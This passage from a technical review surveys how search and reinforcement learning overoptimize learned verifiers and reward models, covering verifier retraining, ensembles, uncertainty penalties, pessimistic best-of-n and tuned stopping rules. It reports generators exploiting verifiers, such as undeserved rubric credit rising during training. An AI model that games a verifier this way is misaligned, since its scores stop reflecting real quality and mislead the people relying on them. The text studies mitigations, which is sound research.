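Jin and colleagues explain in their 2019 review that measuring candidates with good predictions makes the surrogate more accurate around its current optimum, where those candidates lie. If the optimum is false, the measurements reveal the error, and the refitted surrogate no longer directs the search there. Programs can also measure candidates whose predictions are uncertain, which improves the surrogate in regions the search has neglected. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* that current practice still follows this loop of measuring and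 refitting.

Refitting can fail, probably most often because there are too few labels. Han and colleagues fitted three kinds of surrogate to a bumpy two-dimensional test function. With 20 measurements, all three captured only its general trend. With 300, a network pretrained on millions of synthetic tasks fitted it well, while the two conventional models improved much less. If a function with two inputs needs hundreds of measurements, a few labels per round won't be enough to repair a verifier that scores essays.

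Jin and Sendhoff describe an earlier failure of this kind. A program measured the best candidate only once every 50 generations, replaced the worst design in the training set with it, and retrained a neural network. On complex problems, the network misled the search. The replacement rule may have made this worse by gradually removing the bad designs from which the network could have learned what to avoid.

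New labels can also create errors elsewhere. If the verifier in the one-number example can only be a straight line through zero, ten labels, half at *x* = 0.5 and half at *x* = −0.5, give it a slope of 1. Adding the measurement at *x* = 5 changes the least-squares slope to −0.14. The refitted verifier is more accurate at *x* = 5 but less accurate at the ten original points, and it now gives higher scores to negative values of *x* than to positive ones. A climber that follows it to *x* = −5 ends with a true reward of −11.25, far worse than before.

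Even a flexible verifier may have another weakness close to the one that the new labels removed. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that searching for exploits again after every repair worked better than repairing once from exploits collected beforehand, though their verifiers were programmatic rather than learned.

The third danger is that a surrogate refitted only to recent measurements can lose accuracy in regions the search has left, and the search may then return to them. Gräning and colleagues used only the latest 50 evaluations because they wanted a good local fit. Jin and Rasheed describe a compromise: training the surrogate on both the most recent measurements and those closest to the current best design.

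### Retraining verifiers for language models

Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to when a language-model verifier needs retraining. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, observes that tests on candidates produced without a search overstate a verifier's value to a policy that trains against it. This training also changes the data the verifier later receives, so the accuracy measured at release stops being relevant.

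*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how exploitation of a fixed verifier changed during training. The generators wrote medical and scientific answers, and the verifier gave credit for each item on a checklist. Every 25 training steps, a panel of stronger models judged the items for which the generator had newly gained credit. The share of this new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% in the medical runs and from 63% to 75% in the science runs. If labels are limited, this increase is a reason not to use them all at the beginning.

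In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier for best-of-n on answers from a generator that kept improving. They used Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

1. The generator writes 16 solutions to each training problem.
2. The program labels each solution, using the known final answer for maths and test cases for code.
3. Correct solutions go into the generator's training data, and all solutions go into the verifier's.
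4. The researchers retrain the generator from the original pretrained model, and the new generator writes the next 16 solutions.
5. After three rounds, they train the verifier on everything collected.

The labels take little work to produce because a program can check them. The maths set has several thousand training problems, so each round yields on the order of 100,000 labels. But, like the labels of Cobbe and colleagues, they don't reflect bad reasoning.

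Generating 16 solutions in each of three rounds gave better results than generating 48 in one round. The comparison changes both the generator and the verifier, so fresher verifier data may not explain the whole gain. In programming, however, accuracy improved more between successive versions of the verifier than between successive versions of the generator. A fourth round added only 0.3%.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to help choose its own training data. In each round, the generator wrote 64 solutions per programming problem, and they kept the eight correct ones with the highest verifier scores and at most as many incorrect ones. This brought no substantial gain. However, the filter favoured correct solutions that already had high scores, while labels for incorrect solutions with high scores are the ones that should repair exploitation. The experiment therefore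 doesn't show whether training on the search's own mistakes would help.

The training method also mattered. With the same data, a verifier trained in the style of Cobbe and colleagues stopped being effective on maths problems beyond four candidates. The V-STaR verifier learned from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and its accuracy rose until about 16 candidates, then levelled off. So it may be worth trying a different training method on the existing labels before collecting more.

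### Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a verifier on the outputs of a generator that had been optimized against it. They used reinforcement learning rather than search at inference time, but the question of how often to retrain the verifier applies to both. In each of four rounds, the current generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new verifier and optimized the generator against it. Apart from the gold model, the models were very small, with 410 million parameters in the generator and 70 million in the main verifiers.

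In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator moved about 200 nats from its starting point. With retrained verifiers, it stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between verifier score and gold score narrowed with each round, but the improvements were small after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training verifiers on all the labels, old and new, worked best. Verifiers trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons did worse, as did verifiers trained on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds. Since the sample covered every round and still did worse, the number of labels probably explains much of the difference, and forgetting probably explains less. Averaging the scores of old and new verifiers worked nearly as well as pooling the data when the verifiers had 160 million parameters, but not with the smallest models.

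Results also depended on which generator Wolf and colleagues started from after retraining the verifier. Results improved in each round when they went back to the original generator. If they continued from the latest one instead, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. A better verifier could not undo the damage from the earlier one, partly because the generator's answers had become too uniform to give the optimizer much choice.

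Gao and colleagues had worked out in 2022 what retraining should achieve under simpler assumptions. Suppose the optimization covers a total distance *d* (the square root of the KL divergence) in *k* equal rounds, with a new verifier for each. If every round follows the RL curve given earlier, with the same coefficients, and the distances add up, the total gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

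Retraining therefore adds β*d* log *k*. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, about 0.69β*d*, but the first doubling takes one additional verifier, the second takes two, and the third takes four. The gain is also proportional to *d*, so retraining helps more when the optimization goes further. Retraining doesn't change α, so it doesn't affect the ordinary selection of noise.

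The formula fits the diminishing returns in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but not their failed runs. It assumes that every round continues successfully from the last, and this did not happen when the generator had already overoptimized. Gao and colleagues themselves expected the formula to break down once the rounds became too short.

### What this implies for each kind of search

These language-model experiments cover only best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so estimates for the other algorithms have to be based on how they produce candidates. Best-of-n probably needs the least verifier retraining. All its candidates come straight from the generator, so labels on the generator's answers stay relevant until someone changes the generator. Raising *n* from 10 to 1,000 shifts the selection to rarer answers, but developers can prepare by labelling the top-scoring answers from large samples.

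Tree search needs more labels for each answer. Developers can label steps as Snell and colleagues did, by having the generator complete the solution repeatedly from each step. With eight completions from each of ten steps, this takes 80 answer checks instead of one. The partial solutions to label should come from the search itself, because a verifier trained on ordinary partial solutions has had little training on the strange ones that survive several rounds of pruning.

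Hill climbing and crossover should need the most frequent checks, because each round can move candidates outside the region that the last labels covered. If a population keeps its scores from the previous verifier, an overrated candidate also keeps its advantage after the retraining meant to remove it. Rescoring every candidate with the new verifier fixes this and takes little compute, but it doesn't help if the whole population already descends from overrated candidates. In that case, the results of Wolf and colleagues suggest starting again from the generator's own answers.

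## Can uncertainty estimates keep the search away from the verifier's errors?

Uncertainty estimates can keep a search away from some of the verifier's errors. In one set of tests, a penalty on unfamiliar answers prevented most of the fall in best-of-n's accuracy on the kind of problem it was designed for. But such estimates miss bad answers that look familiar and errors that all the models in an ensemble share. A search that maximizes a score adjusted for uncertainty tends to find those answers. There is less evidence on searches that build on their own earlier results, and it is less encouraging.

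### When to be optimistic and when to be pessimistic

Bayesian optimization is an engineering method for problems where each true evaluation is expensive.

1. Fit a surrogate that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every possible design.
2. Combine the two into one number, the acquisition function, and pick the design where it is highest.
3. Run a true evaluation of that design, add the result to the data and repeat.

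The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, whose σ is small near measured designs and grows with distance from them.

A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a design would beat the best value measured so far, *f*\*. A design that turns out worse counts as zero improvement. If the prediction is normally distributed,

$$\mathrm{EI} = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{\sigma}$$

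where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. A simpler choice is the upper confidence bound, μ + κσ, where κ sets how much uncertainty counts. The lower confidence bound, μ − κσ, treats the same uncertainty as a reason to stay away.

Suppose design A has a mean of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, design B has a mean of 6 and an uncertainty of 2, and the best measured value so far is 5.5.

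| Rule (κ = 1) | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 6 | B |
| Expected improvement | 0.04 | 1.07 | B |
| Upper bound | 5.5 | 8 | B |
| Lower bound | 4.5 | 4 | A |

Optimism leads the search to designs where the surrogate may be wrong, but this does little harm if a true evaluation follows, because the measurement corrects the error. Suppose B's true value is 3. The engineer has used up one measurement, but the refitted surrogate now predicts about 3 for B with little uncertainty, so A has the highest upper bound and the engineer tries it next. If B's true value had been 8, the engineer would have found a much better design.

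Without a true evaluation, the user gets B. A search usually arrives at B by comparing many candidates, so the optimizer's curse applies and B may well be worse than A, although it would be the better bet if its mean of 6 were right on average. Smith and Winkler correct for the curse by moving each estimate towards prior expectations. Subtracting κσ is cruder, but it needs no prior expectations and gives some protection in unfamiliar regions, where errors may not average zero. An upper bound would make matters worse, because it favours the candidates with the least reliable scores and there is no true evaluation to correct the mistake.

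Even with true evaluations, bad uncertainty estimates can mislead a search. In *Model Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization and Bayesian Optimization*, Hao, Zhang and Zhou (2024) fitted a Gaussian process and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to seven noisy measurements of a curve. Expected improvement, a rule for choosing where to measure next, chose a worse point when it used the Gaussian process's predictions with the forest's uncertainty estimates. An evolutionary search that kept the top 20% of points by predicted value was much less sensitive to the choice of model.

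They then compared nine methods on 15 benchmark functions, with 500 true evaluations per run. In 20 dimensions, the Bayesian optimization program HEBO had the best average rank, using a Gaussian process. In 50 dimensions, where Gaussian processes took too long, HEBO used a random forest and came seventh or eighth on most functions. An evolutionary search that also used a random forest, but ignored its uncertainty estimates, had the best average rank. The forest's poorer predictions and the extra dimensions probably explain part of HEBO's decline.

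### Ensembles of reward models

The most common uncertainty estimate for a learned verifier comes from training several verifiers and comparing their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) described three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They point out that the mean isn't cautious, because a single verifier can still raise it by overrating an answer. Using the lowest score protects against overrating as long as at least one verifier doesn't overrate the answer.

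Here are three made-up answers, each scored by five models.

| Answer | True reward | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5.5 | 5.5 from all five | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Overrated by one model | 5 | 9, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.8 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Overrated by all five | 2 | 8 from all five | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The two cautious rules rank the sound answer above the one that only one model overrates. But all three rules choose the worst answer, because every model overrates it.

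Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in real ensembles, which they tested with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of differing only in their fine-tuning seed. But some kinds of reward hacking survived even then, because all the members made similar errors.

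Later work explains why more models may not help much. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider *J* judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

while the expected disagreement, the variance of the judges' scores around their mean, is

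$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

With four judges and σ = 1, the two move in opposite directions as the correlation rises.

| Correlation between judges' errors | Error variance of the mean score | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

The verifiers' scores differ least when their mean is least reliable. This difference measures only the error that averaging reduces, not the error the verifiers share, which remains in the mean.

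In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones. They also proved that a shared error can't be detected from the judges' scores alone. If all the judges overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer or a judge whose errors are independent of the others'.

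Afrin and Shihab then used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. Going from one judge to five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the inflation of the selected answer's score. The cautious rules hardly improved on simple averaging. Selecting by the lowest score or with an uncertainty penalty gave a correct answer for 10.8% of problems, compared with 10.0% for the mean. A perfect judge would have selected a correct answer for 36.7%. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the cautious rules.

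*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows that an ensemble can fail under stronger optimization even when its members come from different model families. Four language models judged each maths solution, and the generator trained on the average of their scores. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average score kept rising. The experiment didn't test using the lowest score instead of the average, or adding a penalty for disagreement between the judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models mitigates reward hacking, but notes that models fine-tuned from the same base may not meet that condition.

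### Limiting how much more likely an answer can become

Best-of-n can be made more cautious without estimating uncertainty for individual answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the verifier's error on selected answers using ε², its mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. Best-of-n makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as it was under the generator, so the mean squared error on selected answers is at most *n*ε², and the average error is at most √(*n*ε²).

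Suppose scores and true rewards both run from 0 to 1, and the verifier is perfect except on 1% of answers, which it scores 1 although their true reward is 0. Then ε is 0.1. Best-of-10 draws at least one of these answers about 10% of the time, and best-of-100 about 63% of the time. If no other answer scores 1, best-of-n returns one of these answers whenever it draws any.

How well any algorithm can do also depends on coverage, which measures how readily the generator produces good answers. Let π\* be an ideal policy that one would like to match and π<sub>ref</sub> the generator. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

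$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A high *C* means poor coverage. If the generator is right 2% of the time and the ideal policy gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, *C* is 50. Every algorithm falls short of the ideal policy by at least ¼√(*C*ε²) in some cases, however much compute it uses. With *C* = 50 and ε = 0.02, that is about 3.5 percentage points.

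Best-of-n can fall further short because *n* must be large enough to find a good answer but small enough to avoid the verifier's rare large errors. Huang and colleagues proved that even with the best *n*, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to ε<sup>2/3</sup>, where ε is the verifier's error. If that error fell by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-n would improve by a factor of about 100, while the theoretical limit would improve by a factor of 1,000.

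Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs.

1. Draw *N* answers from the generator and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over all the answers is 1.
3. Use max(0, (score − λ)/β) as each answer's weight.
4. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first accepted answer, or an ordinary sample if none is accepted.

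A larger β makes the program more cautious. Suppose the generator writes four answers equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the program returns the top answer 75% of the time and the second-best 25% of the time. With β = 0.5, it returns the top answer 47.5% of the time. With a large *n*, best-of-*n* would almost always return the top answer.

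With scores between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as before, however large *N* is. With β = 0.25, an answer can become at most five times as likely, so the worthless 1% in the earlier example could make up at most about 5% of the results. Extra samples help the program approach its chosen distribution without adding optimization pressure. Huang and colleagues proved that with the right β and enough samples, the algorithm matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, and that its guarantee doesn't get worse as *N* grows. But the right β depends on *C* and ε, which developers usually don't know.

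The tests used Phi-3-Mini as the generator, four reward models and three sets of problems, with up to 8,192 answers per problem. The pessimistic algorithm did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve combinations, though many differences were not statistically significant. These are the results on grade-school maths, as the lift over the generator's own accuracy:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
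|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism helped most with the worst verifier and not at all with the two best. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each combination but fixed *n* at 8,192 for best-of-n. When answers are either right or wrong, their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* is already close to optimal.

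The limit applies to correct answers too. If 1% of the generator's answers are correct, a limit of five means the program returns a correct answer at most 5% of the time, even with a perfect verifier.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative because it restrains all unusual answers, even those the verifier is unlikely to overrate. Their alternative, "caution", can be more selective because it sets a penalty for each answer. It adapts a technique that rewards reinforcement-learning agents for exploring unfamiliar situations, and turns the reward into a penalty.

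1. Have the generator write ordinary answers to a set of training questions.
2. Run the reward model on them and record its internal activations at one layer.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those activations from the text.
4. For a new question, draw *N* answers and measure the predictor's error on each.
5. Subtract a multiple of this error from the verifier score and return the answer with the highest result.

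The predictor has learned only from ordinary answers, so a large error suggests that an answer is unusual. Training it takes no correctness labels.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator, the OASST reward model and up to 512 answers per problem. They trained the predictor only on grade-school maths. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

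| Selection by | Grade-school maths | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier score | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On grade-school maths, the penalty reduced the drop from the peak to 1.5 points, from 7.7. But choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the verifier score worked nearly as well there. It worked better than combining the score with the penalty on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. A penalty can limit the damage from a verifier that ranks answers poorly, but it can't make the ranking useful.

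Two of the paper's examples suggest that the penalty may work partly by favouring answers that follow the requested format. On a problem about laundry, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in that format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. On another problem, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first. If format does explain part of the gain, the penalty would help less in tasks without a standard format.

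When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of caution. Larger predictors reproduced the activations more accurately but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger predictors also being accurate on unfamiliar text.

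Engineers have similar methods. *Conservative Objective Models*, described earlier, builds the penalty into the surrogate's training, while *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) builds it into the search.

1. Train a generative model on the original designs and keep a copy.
2. Draw designs from the current model and predict their values with the surrogate.
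3. Set a threshold γ near the top of the predicted values.
4. Give each design the weight
$$\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x)}{p_{\text{current}}(x)} \cdot P(\text{true value} \ge \gamma \mid x)$$
5. Retrain the current model on the weighted designs and repeat with a higher threshold.

If a design has become 1,000 times as likely under the current model as under the original, the first factor divides its weight by 1,000. The search can still move towards better designs, but this weighting limits how strongly it favours designs that were unlikely under the original model.

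The second factor uses the surrogate's uncertainty and is optimistic when the threshold is high. With γ = 7, design A from the first example has a 0.003% chance of passing and design B has a 31% chance, so this factor favours B by about 10,000 to 1. All of the method's caution comes from the first factor. In Sinai and colleagues' tests, which took measurements after every round, this method and a close relative found far fewer good sequences than AdaLead. This is consistent with the idea that caution hurts performance when feedback is available, though the algorithms also differed in other ways.

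### Searching for underestimated uncertainty

A search that maximizes a lower bound on quality favours candidates whose score is too high or whose estimated uncertainty is too low. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true quality of zero. The scores of 900 familiar candidates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of 100 unfamiliar ones have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The uncertainty estimate is correct except for ten of the unfamiliar candidates, for which it is 0.5 instead of 2. The search maximizes μ − 3σ, where μ is a candidate's score and σ is the estimated standard deviation of its error.

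| Group | Candidates | Estimated uncertainty | Average highest score | Average highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar and recognized | 90 | 2 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Unfamiliar but not recognized | 10 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The penalty lowers the typical inflation of the winning score from about 5 to about 3. But about nine times out of ten, the winner is now one of the ten candidates (1%) with a wrong uncertainty estimate. A larger κ wouldn't help, because these ten get the same penalty as the familiar candidates.

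Such a small group would barely affect the results of ordinary tests of uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and a Bayesian method that uses a single model. No method was consistently best. On a fixed set of answer pairs, the confidence bounds had calibration errors below 0.01. No search had selected those answers, so the result doesn't show whether the bounds would hold for answers that a search selects.

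The virus-shell experiment by Damani and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates during a search. They trained an ensemble of surrogates and recorded the spread of its predictions for sequences from each round of AdaLead. The surrogate's error grew sharply over the rounds, but the spread did not track that growth. This happened even though the search wasn't maximizing a lower bound, and so wasn't directly selecting sequences with a misleadingly small spread. It may be because models trained on the same data extrapolate in similar ways.

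Damani and colleagues got a better estimate by training a classifier to distinguish the surrogate's training sequences from those the search had produced. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both kinds and gives a sequence a 90% chance of coming from the search, the sequence is about nine times as common among the search's results as in the training data. This ratio rose steadily as the surrogate's error grew, and it separated working virus shells from failed ones better than the ensemble did. Training the classifier requires sequences from the search but no laboratory measurements of them.

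The classifier filtered out the most unfamiliar sequences after the search, and the program then picked the 100 with the highest predicted delivery. The best of these was consistently closer to the best sequence in the whole experiment than the best one picked with an ensemble-based filter, and sometimes it was the best in the experiment. Filtering after the search also prevents the search from adapting its candidates to the filter's errors, although the final selection can still favour sequences that the filter wrongly passes.

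### How exposed each search algorithm is

No experiment here runs all four kinds of search against the same uncertainty estimate, so these comparisons are inferences from how the algorithms work. The uncertainty estimate is probably most reliable for best-of-n, because developers can train and test it on answers from the same generator that supplies the candidates. Afrin and Shihab proved that if the judges' errors have light enough tails, the expected inflation of the winner's score grows no faster than √log *n*, apart from a constant offset for each prompt. Their proof extends to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the same limits on the errors hold for each new candidate, given all the earlier candidates and scores. This condition is hard to check for hill climbing and crossover, and likely to fail.

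In the earlier one-number example, an uncertainty penalty that is too small makes hill climbing fail but barely affects best-of-100. The verifier's score there is *x*, which is too high by *x*²/4. Suppose the program subtracts a penalty of only 0.1*x*². The adjusted score rises until *x* = 5, so a hill climber goes there and gets a true reward of −1.25. Best-of-100 picks the largest *x* among its samples, which averages only 2.51, where the true reward is 0.94. Gradient ascent is probably the most vulnerable, since it can follow the slope of the uncertainty estimate as well as that of the score.

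Crossover is a particular problem for estimates based on familiarity, because each part of a child may be familiar even if the combination is not. In the test by Xu and colleagues, 33% of spliced answers were less likely under the generator than 90% of ordinary ones. A filter with that threshold would let the other 67% through, including any that combined two overrated parts.

Tree search needs an uncertainty estimate for every partial answer, and each pruning decision is another point where an underestimate can affect the result. Tree search is probably still less vulnerable to these underestimates than unconstrained hill climbing, because the generator writes each step.

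Monte Carlo tree search is also somewhat optimistic, because it gives a bonus to rarely visited steps. Further visits to a step give a more precise estimate of how the verifier scores the answers that follow from it, but no information about whether those scores are right.

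## How can one tell when to stop searching?

To decide when to stop searching, developers need to know the true reward of at least some answers, because the verifier score keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. For a given generator, verifier and search algorithm, they can then measure how the true reward changes with the amount of search, and stop where it is highest. Some selection rules also count how many samples agree on an answer. This makes the exact stopping point matter less, but samples can agree on a wrong answer.

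### One peak or several

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study how true reward can change as search increases. Their theorem covers algorithms with a single setting, such as the number of samples *n* in best-of-n. Its main condition is that raising this setting always makes the higher-scoring of any two answers more likely relative to the other. Best-of-n meets this condition. With 10 samples, it is about 200 times as likely to return an answer at the 90th percentile of scores as one at the 50th, and with 20 samples, about 71,000 times as likely.

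According to the theorem, the average true reward then either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. If it changes direction, it may rise and then fall, which is overoptimization, or fall and then rise.

The theorem is too strong as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose answers between the 50th and 60th percentiles of verifier score have a true reward of 1, those between the 99.9th and 99.95th have 5, and all others have 0. The average true reward of best-of-n first peaks at 0.115 with two samples, drops to 0.03 with ten, and then climbs to 1.25 with about 1,390. Someone who tested only up to 20 samples would stop at two. The average true reward of best-of-n has a single peak if true reward has at most one peak along the verifier's ranking.

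### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-n can be adjusted only coarsely, because *n* must be a whole number, and with a large *n* it nearly always returns an answer from the very top of the ranking. Soft best-of-n draws *n* answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). For four answers scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, it picks the top one 25% of the time at λ = 0, 51% at λ = 2 and 98% at λ = 10. If λ stays fixed, drawing more samples brings the results closer to the tilted distribution described earlier but doesn't keep adding optimization pressure.

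Soft best-of-n has two settings, so Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Because μ can be any positive number, developers can make selection stricter than taking a single sample but less strict than taking the best of two. With scores expressed as percentiles, the chosen answer averages the 50th percentile with one sample, the 67th with the best of two, and the 57th with Best-of-Poisson at μ = 0.5.

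Best-of-Poisson also stays within 0.007 nats of the minimum KL divergence required for the same average percentile. It therefore raises the verifier score efficiently, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune finds the best setting for any of these three methods from labelled answers.

1. Generate a set of answers, and record the verifier score and true reward of each.
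2. Convert the verifier scores to percentiles.
3. Calculate how a slightly higher setting would change the average true reward.
4. Find the setting at which this change is zero, and round it to a whole number for best-of-n.

For best-of-n, with *r*(*u*) as the true reward at percentile *u*, step 4 solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The bracket is positive where *u* is above *e*<sup>−1/*n*</sup>. Raising *n* slightly therefore moves probability to the top 9.5% of answers at *n* = 10, and to the top 1% at *n* = 100. More search helps as long as those answers are better, on average, than the ones that lose probability.

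In the paper's toy example, true reward is proportional to *u*<sup>12</sup>(1 − *u*), which rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. The equation gives *n* = 12.5 as the best number of samples. If the best possible answer has a true reward of 1, the average true reward is 0.19 with one sample, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.27 with 100.

The change can also be zero at a trough or at the lower of two peaks, so it is safer to calculate the whole curve from the same labels and take its highest point.

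HedgeTune doesn't need the generator's probabilities, but it does need true rewards. A stronger reward model or a language-model judge can supply them, even if it is too expensive to use on every request. The method is presented as a one-time calibration on a small set of labelled answers, but a small random set contains few of the high-scoring answers that matter most. At *n* = 100, most winners come from the top 1% of scores, and 200 random answers include only about two from that group. Developers can label extra high-scoring answers and give them less weight in the calculation, so that they count in their true proportion.

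### Tests of the method

Khalaf and colleagues first built a verifier with a known defect. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. The artificial verifier gave the same scores, except that it reversed the order among the top 5% to 20% of summaries. As they drew more samples, best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson both improved and then got worse, and HedgeTune located the peaks. Even when the defect affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n at the same *n*, from about 50 samples onwards. However, a developer free to draw fewer samples could avoid much of the loss with ordinary best-of-n.

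The second test used learned verifiers with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. In half of the datasets, a quarter of the labels were wrong. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, and each verifier scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where overoptimization appeared, the tuned methods reached the peak and avoided the decline that followed. Some verifiers disagreed with the gold model throughout, and for those the best setting was no selection. The presentation reports similar success on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU Pro and GPQA, with verifiers of up to 8 billion parameters.

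One can also use labels to decide how much to trust each scorer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines the generator's own probabilities with the scores of one or more reward models, and sets the weights using a small set of answers with known true rewards. The method improved steadily with more samples and beat best-of-n with various reward models.

### Rare wrong answers

When several samples can reach the same final answer, their agreement is a second source of evidence. Majority voting ignores the verifier and returns the most common answer, while the weighted vote described earlier uses both agreement and verifier scores. If a wrong answer appears once in 100 samples with a score of 0.99, and the correct one appears 30 times with an average score of 0.6, best-of-n may return the wrong answer, but the correct one beats it in the weighted vote by 18 to 0.99. As the number of samples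 grows, each answer's share of the total score stabilizes, so the vote depends less on single extreme scores.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, examined which wrong answers get those extreme scores. They used competition maths problems and two generators, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and found that for most problems the final answer of the highest-scoring wrong solution appeared fewer than five times among the samples. They suggest that reward models score rare answers badly because their training data contain few like them. But many wrong answers are rare to begin with, so part of the pattern could arise without any such bias.

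Extra samples sometimes changed the selected answer from correct to wrong. The number of these changes rose with *n* and was higher when a reward model made the selection than with majority voting. But a reward model's choice also changes more easily from wrong to correct. Accuracy levelled off as samples were added, which suggests that the two kinds of change roughly cancelled out.

Majority voting beat best-of-32 on easy problems and lost to it on hard ones, partly because the researchers defined difficulty by how often the generator was right. The majority answer is almost always right when the generator is right nine times in ten, and rarely right when the generator is right once in ten.

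### CRISP

Li and colleagues designed CRISP to combine agreement with verifier scores.

1. Write a batch of complete solutions.
2. Group all the solutions so far by final answer.
3. Give each group the sum of its solutions' normalized verifier scores.
4. If every solution has the same answer, stop and return it.
5. Otherwise, take openings from high-scoring solutions in the leading groups, write new solutions that continue from them, and return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

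Step 4 is a stopping rule that needs no labels. It saves effort on easy problems and keeps the verifier from overturning a unanimous answer. These are the accuracies on competition maths, with the same PRM for every method that uses a verifier:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
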